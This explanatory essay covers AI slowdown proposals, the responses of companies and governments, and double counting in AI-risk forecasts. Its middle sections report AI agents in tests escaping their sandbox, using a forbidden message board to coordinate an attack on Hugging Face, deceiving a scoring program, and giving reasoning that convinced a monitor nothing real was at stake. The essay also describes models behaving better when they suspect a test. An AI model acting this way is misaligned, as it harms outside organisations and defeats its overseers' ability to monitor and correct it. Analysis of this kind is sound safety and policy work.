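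The leading companies' best models may also be further ahead than their public ones. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full use of one inside the company, according to The Straits Times. Rivals can't easily distil a model they can't access, but they can still try to steal it. While holding back its next model, Anthropic moved staff to security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but a company with that many to fix could not have been sure of keeping its lead.

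### What the extra time has to produce

A delay only postpones the danger unless people use the time to address it. In the earlier example of a response that takes 27 months, a nine-month delay would raise the chance that the response comes in time from 47% to 61%.

If the leaders slow down, they could use the time to find a fix that others will adopt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of the time. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

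A year or two is longer than the American lead, so if Amodei is right about how much time the research needs, the leaders can't provide it unless the followers slow down too. The leaders would also have to share what they learned. Amodei expects good safety techniques to spread once companies publish them, partly because job candidates prefer responsible employers. That may work with American companies that compete for the same engineers, but it's less likely to work with a developer who thinks the danger is imaginary, unless the safer method costs little more than the old one.

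The leaders could instead build defences strong enough to stop a rogue system that somebody else creates later. The followers would then not have to cooperate, but the defences would have to protect everyone their systems could harm, including people in countries with no AI industry. Whether that is possible depends largely on which side is right in the disagreement about biological weapons.

The remaining option is a limit that governments can enforce on the followers before they catch up. Carlsmith thinks governments have a good deal of leverage here, because frontier AI needs large numbers of chips, which come from a very specific supply chain. Restraint by the leaders could also make an agreement easier to reach, because a country already holding back gives its rival some reason to believe it will comply.

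### Whom the main proposals would bind

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the broadest coverage, a worldwide halt to frontier AI work that binds every country and company. It would last until researchers were justifiably confident that work could resume without risking a catastrophe, which Barnett and Scher say might take decades of research. A lead of a few months would be nearly useless on that timescale, so it makes sense that they want to bind everybody.

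*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence between states. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each country holds back because its rivals would otherwise sabotage its AI projects, and no signed agreement is needed. Barnett and Scher doubt that a similar arrangement would be stable, because countries would need to see and reach one another's projects. Security would have to stop terrorists from stealing a model while still letting rival governments in. The arrangement might work while training needs many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide, but training could come to need fewer.

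Amodei's plan, which he set out in September, starts with the fewest developers. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps don't have to happen strictly in that order.

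Amodei's November outline for legislation would apply to frontier developers. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, explains that governments could stop a company from even training a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Amodei intends the principles for American states and other countries as well as Congress.

When the weakest link decides the outcome, a common minimum standard of care, with penalties for anyone who falls below it, works better than making people pay for the failures they cause. Varian shows that such liability is not enough, in general, to get the right amount of care from everyone in this case. But the standard only helps if it applies to the weakest link, and an American law would not apply to a Chinese developer.

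Amodei's answer, as *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises it, is that the United States has other ways to slow China down, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. One of those ways is export controls on chips, which helps explain the Chinese commerce ministry's attack on the September essay, reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also argues that safety rules would be too small a burden to change the outcome of the race. For example, a law that slowed American companies by 10% would set them back about two and a half months over two years. They would still be well ahead if they had a nine-month lead, but would lose most of a three-month one.

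| Proposal | Who has to comply | What restrains everyone else | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt (Barnett and Scher) | Every country and developer able to do frontier work | Nobody else is left out, but governments have to monitor the chips | Very hard to agree on, and may have to last for decades |
| Deterrence (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | States that fear sabotage by their rivals | The stronger states would have to police smaller developers | Could lead to war, and fails if projects become easy to hide |
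| Rules for frontier developers (Amodei) | Leading companies, mainly American at first | Export controls and the length of the lead | The followers catch up |

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt, medium under threats of sabotage, and high under light regulation like that of early 2025. They base these ratings on their own judgement and assume each plan is carried out. A halt that most countries sign but one ignores could be worse than it looks, because that country would be building superintelligence.

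Carlsmith is more optimistic about rules within a country than between countries, although he is fairly pessimistic about both. National governments already make competing companies follow common rules, and he thinks it reasonable to ask AI companies for safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial aircraft. No government has such authority over the whole world, and he worries that creating a world government would concentrate too much power. Existing treaties and inspection bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, might do some of what such a government would do.

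A country could also begin with domestic rules and use the time gained to negotiate a wider limit. But the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate, and the American lead is at most about nine months. Governments following this plan would have to start negotiating well before their own companies stopped.

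## How have companies, governments and the public responded so far?

Governments held their first summit on the dangers of advanced AI in November 2023, so by December 2026 they had been responding for about three years. They had faced only small emergencies in that time, so their record is better evidence of how people treat early warnings than of how they would act in the trillion-dollar crisis that Carlsmith's fifth premise assumes.

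### What became of the 2023 measures

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, a campaign group called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no major developer stopped. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their systems before release and have independent experts do some of the testing.

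The first binding American measure was President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. It required companies that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

Britain's summit opened two days after Biden signed the order and ended with a declaration that both the United States and China supported. Governments met again in Seoul in 2024 and in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration.

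Company promises also proved unreliable. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The most serious AI incidents so far came five months later.

Of the responses that have lasted, the most useful may be AISI, which Britain set up around the time of its summit. AISI caught Claude Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders in July 2026. It has its own staff and budget and was still testing models after a change of government, whereas an executive order ended with a change of president.

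### How long the break-ins of 2026 went unnoticed

Also in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision.) Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, a week after the worst of the attack, OpenAI found out that the attackers were its own agents, and it said so publicly the next day.

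People at OpenAI had seen signs much earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. OpenAI says in its technical report that the staff on call traced the alarm to a hacking test and advised that stopping it was unnecessary. A week later, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Staff repaired it, closed the security holes they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

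OpenAI therefore had evidence of the problem about eight weeks before it understood how serious it was. The June alarm worked, but the people who investigated it didn't think it justified stopping a test. The leaders who dealt with the July crash didn't know what the agents' messages meant.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days after OpenAI's announcement, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic found these cases by searching old records, and it encouraged other AI companies to make similar searches. It found a fourth case in August, while collecting records for METR.

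| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face noticed the attack, and OpenAI identified the attackers on 20 July | 16 July, and 21 July for OpenAI's part |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | Before the July search | Anthropic | 30 July |
| A fourth break-in by a Claude model | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | 9 September |
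| Claude Mythos 5 attacks outsiders in a British test | July 2026 | AISI | 4 August |

Anthropic also corrected its first explanation. In July it described its three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements, and that it had been in a hurry to disclose. Companies that report incidents within days will sometimes get the cause wrong, so follow-up reports are to be expected, but this doesn't justify delaying the first report.

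OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the three investigators were Ryan Greenblatt and Ajeya Cotra, who had both written about AI takeover for years. They found that about 1,200 agents had used a message board they were not supposed to have, and 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how to trick the program scoring their test. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour and reasoning. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate.

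These delays are worrying because the agents were not trying very hard to hide from people. Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they worked hard to deceive the scoring program. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to conceal evidence in its four cases. People would presumably take longer to notice a system that tried to hide what it was doing.

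On the other hand, part of the problem was easy to fix. OpenAI already had software that checks an agent's written reasoning for misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may partly reflect hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

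The table also includes only what somebody found. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log every such incident and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

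### Agreement about the danger

In Hobbhahn's 2022 story, the public forgets AI incidents as quickly as an oil spill, but that didn't happen in 2026. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

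A week after OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Some were senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They wanted Washington to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Asking for the means to slow development is a more modest request than asking for a slowdown.

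Amodei went further on 12 September by calling for a slowdown. Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied that night. He told the companies to go ahead and slow down, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know the call had been a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect big companies from competition. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks objected to two things the companies might want in return. He said an exemption from antitrust law would let them form a cartel, and he thought a government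 approval process would displace product liability, the rule that a company pays for the harm its products do.

Sacks was right that a company can slow down without anyone's permission, but competitors who slow down together may break antitrust law by agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Liability has the same weakness as the fines in Tan's race, because nobody could collect after the worst catastrophes.

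When Amodei outlined legislation in November, Sacks added that large companies could absorb the fixed costs of such rules but makers of small, specialised models could not. This objection is fair against rules that cover everybody, but weaker against New York's new law, which applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But an exemption for small companies also covers careless ones, and *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) points out that safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and alter.

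The federal government's main response was an agreement that the companies signed at the White House on 29 September. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of each company's board read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

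The accord resembles the promises that companies made at the White House in July 2023. Three years later, under a different president, the federal government was again relying on voluntary commitments. Regular audits would be an improvement if the companies carry them out.

Congress was alarmed too. Berkowitz reports that before the November elections, legislators begged the Speaker of the House to keep it in session to act on AI, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. By late October, this had partly turned into irritation with the people raising the alarm. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers had come to see AI executives as a political liability.

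The companies tried again on 30 November. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, under which developers would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control, and Microsoft's head of AI said there was no way forward without regulation. VandeHei and Allen observe that eleven weeks after Amodei's first call there were still "no new laws, no real enforcement".

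China is the largest exception to the consensus. Berkowitz saw no similar alarm there in September. Still, the White House took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would help after an incident, but it wouldn't commit either country to slowing down.

### What the public thinks

Americans were uneasy about AI before the break-ins. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, 50% of adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Because both surveys came before the break-ins, they can't measure how the break-ins affected public opinion, but they suggest that politicians who propose such rules already have voters' support.

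Votes are stronger evidence than survey answers because they have consequences. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres. They sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). However, opponents mostly cited electricity bills, water and air pollution, so their votes may not reflect any opinion about misaligned AI. The votes could still slow AI development a little, or companies could just build the data centres in neighbouring counties.

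### What companies and governments can now do

OpenAI's changes are the most concrete result of the break-in. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models the company planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. The company now monitors all training and tests in which models use software tools, if those models are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in.

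A new rule about alarms may matter more than the extra monitoring. OpenAI now expects staff to pause whatever set off a serious alarm if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the people on call had to find a reason to stop the test.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A rival that skipped the monitoring could run about a fifth more AI work on the same chips, which is a temptation if nobody outside the company is checking.

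Outsiders have begun to check on AI companies, with mixed results. METR spent three weeks testing the monitoring that OpenAI had in July and found several ways an agent could have avoided it (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). Anthropic gave METR wide access for eight weeks, with an option to extend, to investigate Anthropic's incidents, and has since begun working with outside evaluators inside the company.

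Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the company's pause a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is guaranteed to take enough time before moving on, and that several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left. Those departures matter because new procedures depend on people with enough experience and authority to use them.

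Neither company has shown that it removed the cause. Anthropic examined its training and found no single root cause. When it recreated the conditions of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. That is progress, but 30% is still a lot, and the newer models may have behaved better partly because they suspected a test. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing real was at stake. A second system, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

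Governments have also gained powers, mostly through laws they had begun working on before the break-ins. The American dates in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The European dates come from The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

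| Law | In force from | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
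| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The reporting deadlines would have made little difference in July. OpenAI went public the day after it realised that its agents were responsible, well within either deadline, and Anthropic could not have reported its January incident before finding it. The delay arose because the companies either didn't notice the problem or noticed something but didn't understand it. Audits might help companies recognise problems sooner if auditors look at how a company handles its alarms as well as at its written policies.

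The American laws mainly require developers to disclose information. The European Commission has more power because it can keep a model off the market, but that threat works best against models that a company wants to sell, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the hacking. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. A formal investigation could settle the question. The Commission plans to open one into each company as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December.

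California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The warnings in May and June will presumably be important evidence. The case could take years, but if California wins, every developer will have a financial reason to take warnings seriously.

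The European Union will also apply strict liability to software from 9 December 2026, so somebody harmed by a defective program will be able to claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. This is close to what Sacks recommends, and it suits harms like stolen data better than it suits a catastrophe.

### Which responses the incidents caused

Governments had begun regulating AI before the break-ins, so not everything that followed was a response to them. California's law was already in force. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, but legislators had written it before the break-ins.

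| | Already under way by July 2026 | Followed the break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The 2023 statements and summits, growing public concern | The calls for a slowdown, the White House accord, the statements of 30 November |
| Legal pressure | The three state laws, the EU AI Act | California's lawsuit, the planned EU investigations |
| Changes in how companies work | AISI's tests, some monitoring at OpenAI | OpenAI's pause, wider monitoring and new rule about alarms, Anthropic's outside evaluators |

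Some cases are hard to classify. OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) on 20 July, the day before it announced its part in the attack. The company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught, and had then designed new tests. So OpenAI was already becoming more careful. The employees' letter is also hard to classify. It came out a week after the announcement, but collecting 1,200 signatures at rival companies probably took longer than that, and the letter was about AI systems that automate AI research.

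Amodei gave two reasons for his September call for a slowdown. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Given the first reason, he might have called for a slowdown even without the attack, though perhaps later and with less support. California would not have filed its lawsuit without the attack.

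For estimating the risk, a response's row in the table matters more than its column. Responses in the top row make later action more likely but don't by themselves stop an AI system. Only those in the bottom row have already changed what happens when an agent misbehaves, and nearly everything in that row's right-hand column is a voluntary measure that a company could drop.

The responses so far refute the idea that people would ignore the danger. The 2026 incidents killed nobody and did minimal economic damage, yet they led to a training pause, a lawsuit and public agreement among fierce competitors. Barnett's forecast of sensible federal rules before 2035 looks more plausible than it did in 2023, though the state laws don't yet fulfil it. There is less evidence for the stronger claim that people will fix the problem, because nobody has yet shown that any of these measures is enough. Showing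 that would require at least outside investigators with no limits on what they may examine, and a model that stops misbehaving even when it has no reason to suspect a test. But most of the measures are only a few months old, so the lack of proof doesn't mean they have failed.

### Is the response fast enough?

The companies moved quickly once they understood what had happened. OpenAI published its full report 36 days after announcing its part in the attack, and the heads of the leading developers were calling for a slowdown less than eight weeks after that announcement. The industry took about two months to investigate and agree on what the evidence meant, compared with nine months in the earlier example of a 27-month response.

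Legislation takes much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act more than five years before it gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. New York's law takes effect about a year after the governor signed it, and Illinois will not require developers to undergo audits until 2028.

AI development didn't visibly slow down in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, some three months after slowing work on the first Astra model for safety reasons. Fable 5.2 set a record on an index combining many ability tests, and the jump was larger than the earlier trend predicted, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's six-week delay applies to its next model, so any effect would only show up later. Without the new precautions, both companies might also have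 released something stronger.

The companies do seem to be holding back stronger models. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. VandeHei and Allen write that Amodei confirmed part of this when he said Anthropic had postponed releases. The report is good evidence that people inside the companies see a danger. But withholding a model protects the public less than it seems to, because a model can do harm while its developers are still testing it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

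There may be little time left to respond. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's investigators calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If Amodei's dates are right, the dangerous period begins between March and September 2027. New York's reporting rules will be in force by then, but the first compulsory audits in Illinois will still be months away.

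## Is the same hope counted twice?

A forecaster double counts when one reason for hope or fear changes the probability of more than one step in a risk decomposition, without allowing for what the earlier steps already imply about that reason. For example, OpenAI's two-week pause in response to the 2026 incidents might suggest that companies won't release systems they don't trust, that they learn from small failures and that they would act in a crisis. Each inference is reasonable, but a forecaster who lowers three probabilities because of the pause may be counting it three times.

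### Where people's efforts enter Carlsmith's premises

The fifth premise is the main correction premise, but Carlsmith also allows for people's efforts in the two premises before it.

| Premise | What people might do to make it false | His probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy | Regulation, liability and public backlash make doubtful systems less attractive, and testing exposes many faults before release | 40% |
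| 4. Misaligned systems do over $1 trillion of damage | People respond well to earlier warning shots, and companies have strong reasons to avoid such large failures | 65% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | The world gets its act together after the damage | 40% |

He gives regulation as one reason to doubt both the third premise and the fourth. This is legitimate as long as each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. If premise 3 is true, regulation did not make dangerous systems unattractive enough. For premise 4, the forecaster then has to consider what regulation could still do after that failure.

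Suppose there is an even chance that governments regulate AI effectively. The invented probabilities below reproduce Carlsmith's figures when the forecaster conditions correctly.

| Premise | Probability with effective regulation | Probability without it | Worlds reaching this premise that have effective regulation | Correct probability | Probability if the forecaster keeps assuming 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
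| 3 | 20% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 35% | 75% | 25% | 65% | 55% |
| 5 | 16% | 44% | 13% | 40% | 30% |

Premise 3 is three times as likely to be true without effective regulation as with it. If the chance of effective regulation starts at 50%, it falls to 25% once premise 3 is assumed true, and to 13% once premise 4 is too. A forecaster who keeps assuming 50% will be too optimistic about the last two premises. With Carlsmith's other numbers, that forecaster would put the overall probability of catastrophe at 3.3% instead of 5.1%.

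Carlsmith seems to have avoided the worst of this double counting. He writes that the probability of premise 4 "goes up a lot" once the two premises before it are true, and that things look dire by the time a forecaster reaches premise 5. In his three-premise version of the argument, he also lowers the alignment premise from 40% to 35%, because that version no longer assumes strong incentives to build the systems. The two figures are consistent if the premise would be only 15% likely without those incentives. So he was keeping track of what each estimate assumed, although this doesn't show whether he adjusted each one enough.

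### Harms's charge against Bentham's Bulldog

Harms argues that the blogger Bentham's Bulldog counts the same hopes repeatedly in reaching a risk estimate of 2.6%. The blogger gives ordinary training a 70% chance of producing an aligned AI and, if that fails, gives better methods a 70% chance. One reason the blogger offers for the second figure is that developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning. But at that stage the blogger has to assume that reinforcement learning has already failed. Harms wonders why the two stages are separate, since a single alignment stage with a 91% chance of success would give the same total.

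Harms makes a similar complaint about catching a scheming AI. The blogger treats this as a reason to expect researchers to solve alignment, because they could read the AI's reasoning and train the scheming away. Harms asks what would happen if more training were only a superficial fix. Catching the AI might still persuade people not to build superintelligence, or to shut it down, but the blogger counts both of those possibilities in separate stages.

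| Stage | How catching a scheming AI could help | What has already failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligence | People see weaker systems scheme and ban it | Nothing |
| Better methods solve alignment | Researchers find out what went wrong and fix it | Any ban, and ordinary training |
| People shut the AI down | A near miss frightens governments | Any earlier ban, and all the alignment methods |
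| The AI can't defeat humanity | People notice its preparations | All of the above, including the shutdown |

The last row comes from the blogger's suggestion that an AI might be unable to design the weapons it needed without running experiments that people would notice. Harms replies that by this stage people have either had no useful warning or failed to act on one. It isn't clear why they would act on the experiments.

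The blogger had anticipated the general objection and denied making the mistake, writing "I'm explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages." The blogger also contrasts AI with Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination, which the statistician Nate Silver had divided into stages. A candidate who got through the first three stages would very probably get through the rest. The blogger thinks that with AI, people would still have a reasonable chance at each stage even if all the earlier ones had failed.

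That is the right rule, but a forecaster can state it and still break it, so the reasons behind a number are better evidence of what it assumes. Some of the blogger's reasons for the second 70% would still apply if ordinary training failed. These include AI lie detectors, tools for reading a model's internal workings, and help from AI with alignment research. Two others, directing the AI's drives and training it in many different environments, sound much more like the methods that would already have failed.

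Even those have a partial defence. When Harms asked, the blogger explained that "ordinary training" means only as much training as companies would naturally do to get a capable agent. Developers who knew that this had failed could train more carefully, and their extra effort would be a new response. But they would have less reason to expect success than they had before the first failure.

The mistake matters more at some stages than at others. If removing the repeated reasons lowers the blogger's estimate of the chance that better methods solve alignment from 70% to 50%, the total risk rises from 2.6% to 4.3%. If the chance of a shutdown also falls from 60% to 40%, the total reaches 6.5%. The first stage hardly matters, because the blogger gives only a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence. Removing that stage would raise the original total only from 2.6% to 2.9%.

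So Harms's charge could more than double the blogger's estimate, but it doesn't turn a small risk into a near certainty. Most of their disagreement is about whether training on human approval can produce an aligned AI, and Harms thinks that question is the hardest to settle.

### Two kinds of world

A forecaster can double count without using the same argument twice. Suppose people are competent in half of all possible worlds and careless in the other half, and nobody knows which kind of world this is. Suppose also that the two failures in the table are independent within each kind of world.

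| | Competent world | Careless world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment fails | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Correction fails | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Both fail | 4% | 64% | 34% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 50% × 50% = 25%, but the true probability that both fail is 34%. The forecaster who gets 25% has counted the hope that the world is competent in full at both steps. Once alignment has failed, that hope should be much weaker, because four out of five worlds where it has failed are careless. The probability that the second step also fails is therefore 68%, and 50% × 68% = 34%.

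The gap widens with more steps. With five steps like these, multiplying the averages gives 3%, while the true figure is 16%.

How much this matters for AI depends on how closely the steps are linked. Carlsmith, replying to Soares in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, says that the difficulty of alignment and the quality of society's response look mostly unrelated. How hard a technical problem is doesn't depend on how sensible legislators are. If alignment failed half the time in both competent and careless worlds, 25% would be right after all. If it failed 35% of the time in competent worlds and 65% in careless ones, the answer would be about 30%.

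But Carlsmith adds that a forecaster's *beliefs* about the steps may be linked even if the facts aren't. A forecaster might be unsure whether to trust Yudkowsky, who expects both that alignment will be very hard and that people will respond badly. If alignment turned out to be very hard, the forecaster would have reason to trust Yudkowsky more about the response too. The calculation is the same as before, with "Yudkowsky is right" and "Yudkowsky is wrong" in place of the careless and competent worlds.

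### Counting the same fear twice

Someone who believes that society is incompetent can make the opposite mistake and raise the probability at every step for that reason. In the two-worlds example, a forecaster who uses the careless world's figures throughout will report 64%, which is right only if the world is certainly careless. A subtler error is to use 68% for both steps, which gives 46%. That figure of 68% is right for the correction step, which comes after alignment has failed, but at the first step there is no evidence yet that the world is careless.

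Soares is a natural test case because his low opinion of society's competence affects his view of nearly every step. Using Carlsmith's three-premise version, he gives 85% to the technology arriving by 2070, 95% to the alignment premise and 95% to catastrophe following from it, which multiply to about 77%. He expects people to fail even if alignment isn't extraordinarily hard, because they will have little time between the first sufficiently capable system and somebody's decision to deploy one, and because they will talk themselves into deploying systems that look unsafe. He also expects them to waste any warning shots.

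Soares defends high probabilities for the later steps by arguing that a world that has passed the first one or two probably contains "some underlying force" that makes the rest likely too. This reasoning produced the 68%, and it is sound, but it can't justify a high probability for the first step where people might fail. A high probability there would require him to be confident from the start that society is incompetent.

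The next table shows how confident, using invented values. In it, each of the last two steps fails 99% of the time in an incompetent world and 60% of the time in a competent one.

| Initial chance that the world is incompetent | Alignment fails | Correction fails, given that | Total, with 85% for the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 97% | 78% |
| 50% | 80% | 84% | 57% |
| 10% | 64% | 66% | 36% |

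Someone who starts out 90% sure that society is incompetent gets almost exactly Soares's figures, so his arithmetic passes the test. Linking the steps makes little difference when probabilities are this close to 100%. But his two 95% figures are less separate than they look, because evidence that society is more competent than he thought would lower both. Lowering the starting 90% to 50% cuts the total by 21 points.

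He supports his low opinion of society's competence mainly with the 2016 American elections and the response to Covid-19. The pauses and new alarm rules of 2026 are evidence against that opinion. One of his reasons, his doubt that there will be a large warning shot, doesn't depend on competence.

Incompetence also doesn't always make matters worse, since a clumsy, overcautious society might do poor alignment research but still ban the technology.

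Pessimists can also go wrong by multiplying the probabilities of the conditions for survival. Soares gives an example with three things humanity might need: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he says are not his own, gives a 22.5% chance of getting all three. As with Harms's five conditions for a shutdown, that figure is too low if the conditions tend to occur together.

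Carlsmith objects that humanity may not need all three. Suppose humanity is certain to survive if it gets all three and has a 20% chance of surviving otherwise. Its overall chance of survival is then 38%.

### Ways to avoid it

The simplest way to avoid double counting is to give each response a date and count it in full at only one step. In Carlsmith's argument, the natural dividing lines are the deployment of a dangerous system and the point when damage passes a trillion dollars.

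| When people respond | Example | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Before a dangerous system is deployed | A company delays a release because it fears being sued | 3 |
| After smaller incidents | A government bans a type of system that has stolen money | 4 |
| After a trillion dollars of damage | Governments shut down large data centres | 5 |

A law passed before deployment may still have inspectors at work when the damage starts, and a forecaster can take account of them at premise 5. But they will have failed to prevent the disaster, so the forecaster should expect less from them than from inspectors in general.

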